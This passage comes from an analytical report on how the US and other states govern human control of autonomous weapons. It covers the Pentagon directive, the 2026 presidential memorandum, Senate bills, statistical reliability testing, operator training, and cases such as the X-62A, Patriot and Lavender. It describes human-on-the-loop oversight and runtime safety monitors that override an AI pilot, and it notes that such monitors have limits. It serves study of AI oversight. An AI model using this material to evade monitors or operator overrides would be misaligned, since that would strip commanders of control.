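| Monitoring | No separate check | A scheme exists to detect changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Many weapons are exempt from this process. The first exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons. The second covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment, not people, as targets. The third covers non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act on equipment without striking it.

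The base-defence system would qualify for the exemption in two of its three modes. With a human in the loop it is semi-autonomous, and with a human on the loop it is an operator-supervised defence of a base. With a human out of the loop, no operator can end an engagement, so the exemption no longer applies and the system needs both reviews. The local commander cannot avoid those reviews by ceasing to supervise the system, because the directive requires the heads of the US regional commands to keep exempt weapons within their exempt uses. An exemption removes only the senior review, so the rules on testing, training and controls still apply.

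Michael Horowitz argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the Pentagon's ordinary reviews are enough to keep defensive weapons of this kind safe. Horowitz, a political scientist who co-wrote the studies of automation bias described earlier, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. The Phalanx gun, which the Navy has used since 1980, supports his argument, but Patriot and Aegis count against it because both were being used defensively when they shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

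In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The testing rules and the duty to certify operators still apply, but the waiver removes the step in which officials from outside the service check that the training works.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever it uses force. Its glossary does not define the phrase. Horowitz points out that the document never uses the words "human in the loop", though many people assume that is what the phrase means, and that the drafters left them out on purpose. On this account, the policy requires an accountable person to make an informed decision before force is used, and that person can make it well before the system selects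 a target.

With Phalanx, a commander authorises the ship's defence and an operator switches the gun to automatic. Horowitz also imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target while out of radio contact. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but both the commander who authorised the use of force and the operator who fired the missile have exercised judgment. In a harder case, a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to attack enemy bombers and is accountable for whatever it hits. Horowitz expects that an autonomous tank would need much closer oversight and a narrower mission, because a ground battle involves so many kinds of objects and situations.

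The directive's text surely does not require a human in the loop, since it explains how to get approval for weapons that pick their own targets. Horowitz complains that even senior Pentagon leaders say there is such a requirement, and he thinks the mistake could slow down weapons that US forces would need in a war without reliable communications. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a separate US policy from 2022 commits the US to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on their use.

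This reading excludes very little. A commander authorises almost every deliberate attack, so almost every attack involves human judgment, and the test depends on what level of judgment is "appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" instead. The US government has consistently opposed that phrase because, Horowitz explains, it implies more supervision than many ordinary guided weapons have. A pilot who fires an older radar-guided missile, for example, cannot call it back, but usually has a particular aircraft in mind. The campaigners' objection is strongest when a commander sends a weapon to search a large area for hours, because the commander knows much less about what it will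 find.

### Do the rules change as a system matures?

The directive does not adjust the depth of training or the operator's authority to a system's record. Before formal development, it leaves researchers largely free to build prototypes and experiment, as Horowitz stresses. The senior reviews then require more evidence at the second stage than at the first. After that, the rules stay the same however long a weapon has been in service. The rigour of testing is supposed to match the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and a good record does not reduce those consequences.

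The definition of fielding covers any weapon that a force has put into operational use, even if the programme is officially still a prototyping effort. If the Air Force sent an early version of the base-defence system to guard a real base, the rules for fielded weapons would apply even if the Air Force called it a prototype.

However, a weapon that has passed senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially from those the officials approved. Much like the idea of tested conditions, this rule accounts for evidence that no longer applies. But the directive has no procedure for giving a system more freedom because the evidence has improved.

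That caution makes sense for weapons that go through senior review, but it leaves a gap for exempt weapons. The base-defence system is exempt whether the operator approves each shot or can only veto, so the directive requires no senior decision to switch between the two. The service or the commander can make the change through local doctrine. The Army did something similar when it began running Patriot in automatic mode in 1991. Just Security observes that only doctrine and policy keep some current weapons semi-autonomous, although they could already run by themselves.

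### The order to revise the directive

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for annual reviews after that. The previous version had stood for more than ten years, so annual reviews could help the directive keep up with fast-changing software.

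The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing. It distinguishes reliability, which means performing without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which extends to conditions the designers did not intend. A weapon with an excellent record at one base has proved reliable there but may not be robust. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit, so a system that people could correct only after a wrong engagement would seem to meet it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, interprets the standard more strictly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen describes a system that people can cut off the moment it goes wrong.

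The White House asked for a national-security AI curriculum within 120 days to teach staff the rules for using AI systems and the systems' limitations. This general education could not replace certification on a particular weapon. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if US forces depend on it. This clause is widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Under it, the maker of the base-defence software could not keep a secret off switch, even for emergencies.

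Critics worried about what the Pentagon would cut to meet the deadline. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if it compressed testing or curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgment. He asked six questions, according to his office, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The memorandum does not order weaker testing, and Nguyen fairly reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. But it gives officials no guidance for cases where a test programme needs six more months and a commander wants the weapon now.

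In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put it at the centre of the Washington argument over military AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued a revised directive, so anyone applying the 2023 rules should first check that they are still in force. Hegseth issued separate guidance on counter-drone weapons in the autumn. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it aims to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons. A system like the one on the base is exempt from senior review in its supervised modes, so those ordinary approvals are the main check before it enters service.

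### The Senate's human-control provision

Congress could take some of these questions out of the Pentagon's hands. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The text kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as the Arms Control Association describes it, went on to list what a system must provide:

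- supervision by human operators
- methods for intervening in or ending its operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

This provision covers overrides in more detail than the directive does, but it is unclear whether people must be able to intervene until the moment of impact or only before launch. The first reading would seem to rule out Horowitz's missile, while the second would change little. The committee was not opposed to these weapons, since it urged the Pentagon in the same text to "maximize uses" of the technology.

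The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be its most useful part for judging a system's maturity. With such a record, later commanders could have weighed Patriot's apparent success in 1991 against more than anecdotes of near-fratricides. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

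Much of the text came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and parts came from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the president's memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. That probably overstates the amendment's effect. Writing the 2023 directive into law would make the policy harder to change, but the directive does not require a human in each attack. Nguyen also wants Congress to legislate, but by writing the revised rules into law after the Pentagon issues them. If the revised rules were weaker than the directive, the two approaches would produce quite different laws.

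The campaign continued in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong safeguards in the final bill. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text that negotiators had based on the committee's draft and the version the House passed in July. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, similar to the system on the base. The human-control provision is safest to treat as a committee proposal until someone confirms that the compromise includes it.

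### Rules beyond the United States

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. Its closest equivalent to a duty to override is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Britain has ratified and the United States has not. Article 57 requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This cannot become apparent if nobody is watching the attack, and lawyers disagree about whether forces may carry out attacks that nobody watches.

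The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding. Under the declaration, states should make sure that the people who use or approve military AI are trained to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The Pentagon's directive does not mention automation bias by name. States should also have safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The declaration covers more than the directive because it applies to military AI in general, including software that only advises.

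UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In a 2023 report, the participating states agreed by consensus that states should, when necessary, take measures such as training and instructing operators and limiting the weapons' targets, duration and area of operation. That year, the US, Britain and several allies also proposed draft articles that listed self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms as possible precautions. Under a later mandate, the group holding the talks is to work out the elements of an agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

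The conference also works by consensus, so one state can block a treaty. Human Rights Watch has therefore urged governments to negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions. Defenders of the present forum reply that a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the forces most likely to use these weapons. Neither route would quickly change what an operator has to know, because opening negotiations does not change any country's training rules.

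Britain's equivalent of the directive is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication on dependable AI. It implements principles from 2022, when the ministry also ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as vague as the American one. On training, the principles require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs. They also call for regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly as it learns or moves into new contexts. Of all these rules, this comes closest to requiring a force to keep demonstrating that a system is reliable. But it applies to the machine's performance and does not specify how much authority the operator should regain if a review goes badly.

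## Testing a system before giving it more authority

The Pentagon's directive does not set a figure for "sufficient confidence", so anyone who wants to move the base-defence system from in the loop to on the loop has to decide what to test and how much confidence a clean record justifies. The most detailed official advice for test teams is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is not a directive. It covers military machines that act physically, but not software that only advises people.

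### From simulation to real crews

Testers first run the software through simulated scenarios, potentially trillions of them, much faster than real time. They also use automated tools to search its source code for inputs that lead to unacceptable decisions. They then run the software on the computer it will use in the field to check that it decides quickly enough. Next, they connect operator simulators, so people take part before anything flies. For the base, operators would watch simulated drones on a realistic console while testers checked whether the operators' confidence in the software matched its accuracy.

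The next tests use live equipment. The real radar and gun might first respond to simulated drones. The system is then tried on a closed range where the test team controls everything it encounters. In operational testing, crews use the system in a realistic exercise alongside other units.

Weather, terrain, clutter and enemy behaviour can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Simulations can cover many situations only because they simplify them, while realistic exercises are too slow and expensive to cover more than a few. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to alternate between large batches of cheap tests and small numbers of accurate ones. They start with one component, such as a camera and the classifier it feeds, and work up to the whole system. If a live trial contradicts the simulation, they look for the flaw in the model, fix it and run the batch again.

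*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on the ethics of developing such weapons, puts less trust in simulation and argues for data from actual conditions when the risks of deployment are especially high. That seems right for a final decision to field a weapon, but nobody can collect real data on an enemy drone that has not been built yet.

The guidebook advises testers to save money by concentrating on conditions where the result is in doubt, since they learn little from a trial that the software is sure to pass or fail. These trials help testers find faults, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the system will fail in service because they don't represent ordinary use. After the hard trials, testers need to freeze the software and estimate its failure rate only from a separate set of trials that represents the conditions of use.

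### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that in each trial, one harmless object, such as a friendly drone or a helicopter, passes through the airspace the base-defence system guards. The system fails if it attacks the object. (All the numbers for the base are illustrative.) If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is therefore about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

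A system that attacks at least one in every 1,000 harmless objects would get through 3,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. A system that passes all 3,000 may have a far lower failure rate, but that many trials aren't enough to show it.

Whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on what the testers counted. If 200 harmless objects pass the base each day and the system wrongly engages 1 in 1,000 of them, it makes a wrong engagement every five days on average. Patriot's 2003 record likewise looked excellent when errors were counted per friendly flight but terrible when they were counted per engagement.

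Each failure during the test raises the number of trials needed:

| Wrong engagements during the test | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 10,500 | about 105,000 |

One wrong engagement in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and it takes roughly 1,700 more error-free trials to bring the limit back down to 1 in 1,000. Testers should decide beforehand whether to allow these extra trials. If they do, a system whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 7.6% chance of passing, up from 5%.

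The table also assumes that the software stays the same. Engineers will usually want to fix the fault, and the earlier trials will then have been run on a version that no longer exists. The strict course is to restart the trial count from zero. The Department of Defense also suggests Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier evidence with new results, and growth curves, which plot failures over time and project the trend. Both are sensible tools for judging whether a design is improving, but they are weaker grounds for giving the system more authority, because using them means assuming that the fix caused no new fault, and most growth models don't account for changes in the environment.

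A good system can fail the test through bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than the requirement, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. After a failure, its maker has a strong incentive to argue that the trial shouldn't count. Testers can limit this problem by writing down in advance what makes a trial void. Wood (2023) argues more broadly in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that if the public treats every failure in testing as a reason to abandon a weapon, developers will reveal fewer errors without reducing the number that occur.

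### Why similar trials prove less

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 passes come from 30 set-ups, each with its own drone, route and weather, and each flown 100 times. If the result depends entirely on the set-up, the repeats add no information, so the testers really have 30 trials and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 10. Even if results within a set-up have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction divides 3,000 by 1 + (99 × 0.1), which leaves about 275 effective trials and a limit of about 1 in 90.

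An overall rate can also obscure how little evidence there is for some conditions. If 2,900 of the trials took place in clear weather and 100 in fog, the limit for fog alone is about 3 in 100. Wood recounts that in February 2007 six F-22 fighters lost their navigation and parts of their communications and fuel systems as they crossed the international date line. Flights that stayed on one side of the line would not have revealed that fault, however many there were.

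Simulated trials have the same weakness. A million runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate inside the simulator, but if every simulated bird flies the same way, those runs may amount to a test against one bird. Live trials can show whether the simulator is accurate, but only for the conditions tested in both.

At 20 flights a day, 3,000 live trials would take 150 days and 30,000 would take more than four years. The base could collect trials faster by running the system with the gun disconnected and recording what it would have attacked. With 200 harmless objects a day, that would give 30,000 trials in 150 days. But many of them will involve the same helicopter and the same gulls, so the number of independent trials is much smaller.

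For the base, a claim of demonstrated reliability might therefore be "fewer than 1 wrong engagement per 1,000 harmless objects, at 95% confidence, with this software version, by day, in dry weather and without jamming".

### Measuring the operators

Testers could run all of those trials without an operator. *Should you Rely on That AI?* reports on a 2021 workshop on testing military AI held by ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. Participants complained that developers often treat the operator as an afterthought, and ARLIS recommends testing the human and the machine as one system, under the conditions in which they will be used. The Department of Defense agrees with much of this but admits that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature.

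The department's advice depends on the control mode. With a human in the loop, testers should check that the display lets the operator make an informed decision. With a human on the loop, they should check that the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and that the person responds effectively. Testers should also cover transitions between modes, and cases in which the system needs a person to step in and nobody does.

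During a simulated shift on the base, testers could plant errors by making the software label a friendly drone as hostile without warning the operator. They would record how many of these errors operators catch, how many correct attacks they stop, and how long each decision takes to reach the weapon. Testers would need to consider the first two counts together, because an operator could catch every planted error by vetoing every attack, which would leave the base undefended, or avoid stopping any correct attack by vetoing nothing.

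Suppose operators veto 48 of 60 planted errors and 30 of 600 correct attacks. They catch 80% of the errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%, and wrongly stop 5% of the correct attacks. But if six of the 48 vetoes arrived after the gun had fired, the operators prevented only 42 of the 60 wrong engagements, or 70%. An average response time could easily hide the six late vetoes, so testers should report the share of vetoes that arrive within the decision window.

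The result also depends on how often testers plant errors. If one label in ten is wrong, operators soon learn to look for mistakes, whereas in service they may go weeks without seeing one. Planting one error in each eight-hour shift is more realistic, but 60 errors would take 60 shifts. Testers should also spread these shifts over many operators, because the same person will tend to respond in similar ways each time. Few programmes will want to pay for this, but a short trial with frequent errors is still worth running as a best case, since a crew that does badly in it is unlikely to do better when errors are rare.

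The Department of Defense warns that questionnaires about how operators feel are not enough, and that even accuracy and reaction time can miss much of what matters. It wants testers to measure whether operators perceive the situation, understand it and can predict what will happen next, including when they are tired or overloaded. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because technical scores may not reflect how well a system performs in operations. For instance, the base's classifier could become more accurate overall by getting better at identifying birds, while getting worse at identifying friendly drones.

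Crew results also affect how reliable the software has to be. If the software proposes a wrong attack once in 200 trials and the crew stops four out of five in time, one wrong attack goes ahead in every 1,000 trials. Showing that the software errs less than once in 200 takes only about 600 trials without an error. However, this calculation assumes that crews catch real errors as often as planted ones. The software and the person watching the camera's picture may both misidentify a distant drone with the sun behind it. Testers can make the assumption safer by planting mistakes the software made in earlier trials.

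### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense suggests certifying an autonomous system for particular tasks and adding more as it matures, much as forces do with human trainees. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* quotes a similar proposal for "graded autonomy", which compares the system to a medical resident who gradually does more without supervision. Applied to the base, the steps might look like this:

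| Authority | Evidence needed first |
| --- | --- |
| Label objects with the gun disconnected | Simulations, and tests of the classifier on recorded data |
| Propose attacks for an operator to approve | Live trials on a closed range, and crews who catch planted errors in simulators |
| Attack unless an operator vetoes it, by day and against one type of drone | Enough representative trials to limit the failure rate, and vetoes that reach the weapon in time |
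| Attack with nobody able to step in | A failure limit for the system alone, in every condition where it will run |

The comparison with trainees is imperfect because a resident who handles many cases well has probably shown judgment that carries over to related ones, while a classifier that recognises one type of drone may fail on another that looks much the same to a person. Each new task therefore needs its own evidence.

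### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test AI pilots. Its best-known flights were part of a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the software learned to dogfight through "billions" of simulations, where it consistently beat human pilots. But the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team had to add such rules before live flights.

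The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor it and switch between AI agents. They had full authority to override the AI, with a safety switch that worked independently of it. The AI began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes with F-16s flown by people, at up to 1,200 miles per hour and within 2,000 feet. The pilots never had to take over. The dogfight results are classified.

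This arrangement suited such an early stage, but the lack of takeovers is weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had tested the same software, the 95% upper confidence limit on the takeover rate would be about 13% of flights. But Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the flights. It is also unclear how many of the flights were dogfights, because Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights began, while Kohler gives 21 as the total.

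The dogfights also didn't test whether a pilot would use the override switch in time, because nobody used it. At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in a little over a second. Two test pilots watching one aircraft on a dangerous flight are probably about as alert as supervisors ever get, so their performance would be a poor guide to an ordinary crew's.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft did not yet deal with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The school filled the first gap in April 2026, when an AI agent used a live infrared sensor to find its target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts across eight flights. Kohler's account for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems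 Upgrades*, describes the same tests but does not mention failed attempts or pilot interventions. Readers cannot calculate a success rate without the number of attempts. More evidence should follow, since the Air Force has begun autonomy tests on other modified F-16s (Stassis, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, 2026).

In another set of flights on the X-62A, software could override the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a program that constantly predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, the program blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre, raising the backup's weight from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the program overrides the pilot completely. In 14 test scenarios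 over five flights, the program kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when pilots deliberately tried to break them.

Fourteen scenarios without a failure would support only a weak upper limit on the failure rate, about 19%. But the stronger evidence is mathematical, because the method guarantees that the limits hold if the model of the aircraft is accurate enough, and the flights test whether it is. The Department of Defense says that testers can accept weaker evidence about an autonomous system if it carries a validated safety monitor, which can step in when the system is about to do something unacceptable. That is reasonable for limits a monitor can measure. On the base, a monitor could stop the gun from firing towards the village, but it could not reliably stop attacks on friendly drones, because it would have to recognise them, which is the ability in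 doubt.

### Lavender and the 90% sample

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an Israeli military targeting program. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found about 90% correct, and the army then approved wide use of its lists. Officers did not have to examine why the software had chosen someone, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At its peak, the software had reportedly marked about 37,000 people.

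The Israeli army denies this. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the sample was large enough to estimate the error rate fairly well. For example, if staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names in a list of 37,000. A larger sample would have narrowed that range but would not have made the list safer to use.

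An error rate of 10% could justify using the list to decide whom to investigate, but only if analysts then looked for independent evidence on each person. That rate is 100 times the 1 in 1,000 in the base example, although the two rates measure different things.

The sample also applies only to the list as it stood when the sample was taken. The officers said the threshold for marking someone changed during the war. Lowering it would add people whom the software rated as less likely to belong to Hamas, so the error rate would probably rise. Staff who checked the names against the same data the software had used could have repeated its mistakes. Even a correct finding that someone belonged to Hamas would not establish whether they were in the building at the time of an attack, or who else was there.

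The 90% figure also did not measure how well officers reviewed the names. An officer who checks only that a target is a man can catch the women on the list but not the men listed by mistake. The army could have tested the officers' review by adding the names of known civilian men to a mock list and counting how many the officers removed.

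## Training operators at each stage

When crews in a trial catch too few planted errors, an armed force can redesign the system or train its operators better. Under US rules, each service decides how much training is enough. What operators need to know depends partly on how mature the system is.

During developmental testing, operators should try to make the system fail. For example, they might fly a friendly drone low over the trees or straight out of the sun to see how the software labels it. They need to understand the design well enough to guess where it is weak, and to record what they find so later crews can learn from it.

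Ordinary military crews take over for operational testing, and their training should match what crews in service will get. If the trial crew spends three months with the maker's engineers and later crews get a three-week course, the trial will overstate how many errors those later crews will catch.

The first units to use a system on real operations discover limits that no test revealed. Hawley tells first-time users of automation to expect a period of debugging, and to work out for themselves how to use the system rather than accept its developers' ideas. On the base, these operators have to recognise a fault, save the data and report it, even if the fault caused no harm. A crew can learn to ignore a recurring false alarm, but unless it reports the fault, crews at other bases won't know about it.

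Once the system is in wide use, most operators have never seen it make a serious mistake. Earlier crews learned how it fails by watching it fail, but later crews have to get that experience in training and retain it for months until a real error occurs.

### Four things to learn

An operator of the base-defence system has four fairly separate things to learn:

- **Working the controls:** reading the display, changing the control mode, choosing a weapon and recalling an interceptor drone.
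- **How the system fails:** knowing, for example, that the software confuses friendly drones with hostile ones when the sun is low.
- **Tactical judgement:** deciding whether an object is a threat, given the day's flight schedule, recent attacks and the village beyond the fence.
- **Overriding:** noticing a mistake and stopping the attack within the decision window, while tired or under pressure.

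*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) distinguishes knowing about a job from knowing how to do it, and warns that classroom lessons do not teach people how to do it. An operator could pass a written exam on the classifier's weaknesses and still freeze when it marks a friendly drone as hostile.

### Whether a mature system needs less training

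Automation has made small attack drones in Ukraine easier to use. A pilot who steers one by video has to keep it aimed at a moving target in the last seconds of flight, when jamming may break up the picture. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target and software flies the last stretch. Because the software does some of the hardest flying, a new pilot should need fewer hours of practice at the controls. But the pilot still has to tell a Russian vehicle from a Ukrainian one before marking it.

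Hawley calls it a common myth that people need less expertise as automation increases. Automated systems tend to be more complicated than the ones they replace, and an operator who has to step in must understand how the software reached its decision. Automation can also prevent people from gaining that expertise. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that filtering software deprives novices of the raw cues from which experts learn to recognise patterns. On the base, an operator who sees only the label "bird" never learns how a gull's flight differs from a small drone's.

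These two views are mostly about different skills, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an operator once identified 200 objects a day by eye, and the software now handles all but one. (All the numbers for the base are illustrative.) The job takes much less time, but the remaining object is probably hard, and the operator no longer has 199 easier ones to learn from.

| Skill | Likely need for training as the system matures | Reason |
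| --- | --- | --- |
| Working the controls | Falls | Software does more of the routine steps, and designers improve the display |
| How the system fails | Stays about the same, but the content changes | Engineers fix the obvious faults, and the remaining ones are rarer and stranger |
| Tactical judgement | Stays the same or rises | The operator sees fewer ordinary cases and a larger share of difficult ones |
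| Overriding | Rises | Daily work provides almost no practice |

Deeper training helps only if operators have time to use it. If a gun fires two seconds after an alert, an expert may do no better than a novice. Hawley himself is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This is a strong reason not to rely on training to make up for a badly designed override, but a weaker reason to cut training, since untrained operators would do even worse when there is time to act.

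### Retraining the Patriot crews

The Army's investigation of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns thoroughly reviewed operator training. The official board of inquiry thought the Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Crews had practised fixed drills, which suit jobs whose steps come in a known order, such as setting up a launcher, but in an air battle the right next step depends on what is happening. Hawley and colleagues point out that a trainee could meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle.

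They also found that courses ended on a set date whether or not the trainees were competent. Much of the training in units was what they call free play, in which crews ran through a scenario without an expert to watch and correct them. According to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, the Army also rarely analyzed properly what the job involved. Such an analysis matters for any system that changes from human in the loop to human on the loop, because a course based on the old job will teach the wrong things.

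Hawley and colleagues also compared how long it took people to qualify for similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify | How trainees spent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | Four months of Patriot courses, then as little as four months in a unit |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months in a unit |
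| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with time in a unit, starting as an assistant |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then two to three years as an apprentice |

The gap is large, but the comparison exaggerates it somewhat because the Israeli total includes a general course for new officers, and about half of it is time in a unit rather than in class. Hawley and colleagues don't show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes, and they say that neither comparison gives the "right" training time. They also cite an estimate that people need at least 5,000 hours of practice to become entry-level experts in any complex activity. They equate this with two years of full-time work, but at 40 hours a week it would take nearly two and a half. The estimate isn't specific to air defence, so it is a poor basis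 for setting the length of a course.

Their advice on how operators should practise is more useful. Operators should first master routine operations and then train on confusing scenarios that include surprises. An instructor should explain afterwards why each decision was right or wrong. A scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start playing to win. Adding the two 2003 accidents to the course is also not enough, because they are examples of a wider class of failure, and crews who rehearse only those two will not learn to recognise the others.

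Hawley and colleagues also wanted the Army to be "brutally honest" with crews about reliability. Testers should find out when and why the system performs badly, and crews should then practise in those conditions so that they learn when to trust the system and when to question it. On the base, that might mean accepting the software's labels on a clear morning but checking every one against the camera at dusk. Hawley and colleagues doubted that even well-prepared operators could always make this distinction, and called for more research.

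The Army adopted part of this advice. Hawley reported that by 2017 it accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Its courses included incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to query the system about how it had classified an object. But the Army had mostly added these lessons to the old courses without making training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. This is the most worrying point because it suggests that crews had learned to handle the particular surprises in the course but not new ones. Hawley gives no count of these incidents, so it is hard to tell how much the retraining helped.

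### What Patriot soldiers found hardest

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier ranked eight problems by how much harm they could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, 6.9, followed by trouble combining information into an accurate picture of the situation, at 5.6. Automation bias averaged only 3.0.

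Many of the soldiers said they would not simply go along with the system because the Army had warned them so often about automation bias. They may be right, but people who trust a machine too much have trouble noticing it. The more experienced soldiers warned that operators could still rely too heavily on the system in other ways. The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, ranked automation bias higher than others did, but the groups were too small to compare reliably.

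Drzymala and colleagues argue convincingly that the low ranking for automation bias and the high ranking for poor understanding are connected. An operator who doesn't know that a maintenance fault can distort the display has no reason to question what it shows. A lecture on blind trust would not fix this, even though the operator appears to trust the system blindly. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment, when they had both the time and the equipment.

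The study ends with seven proposals for training:

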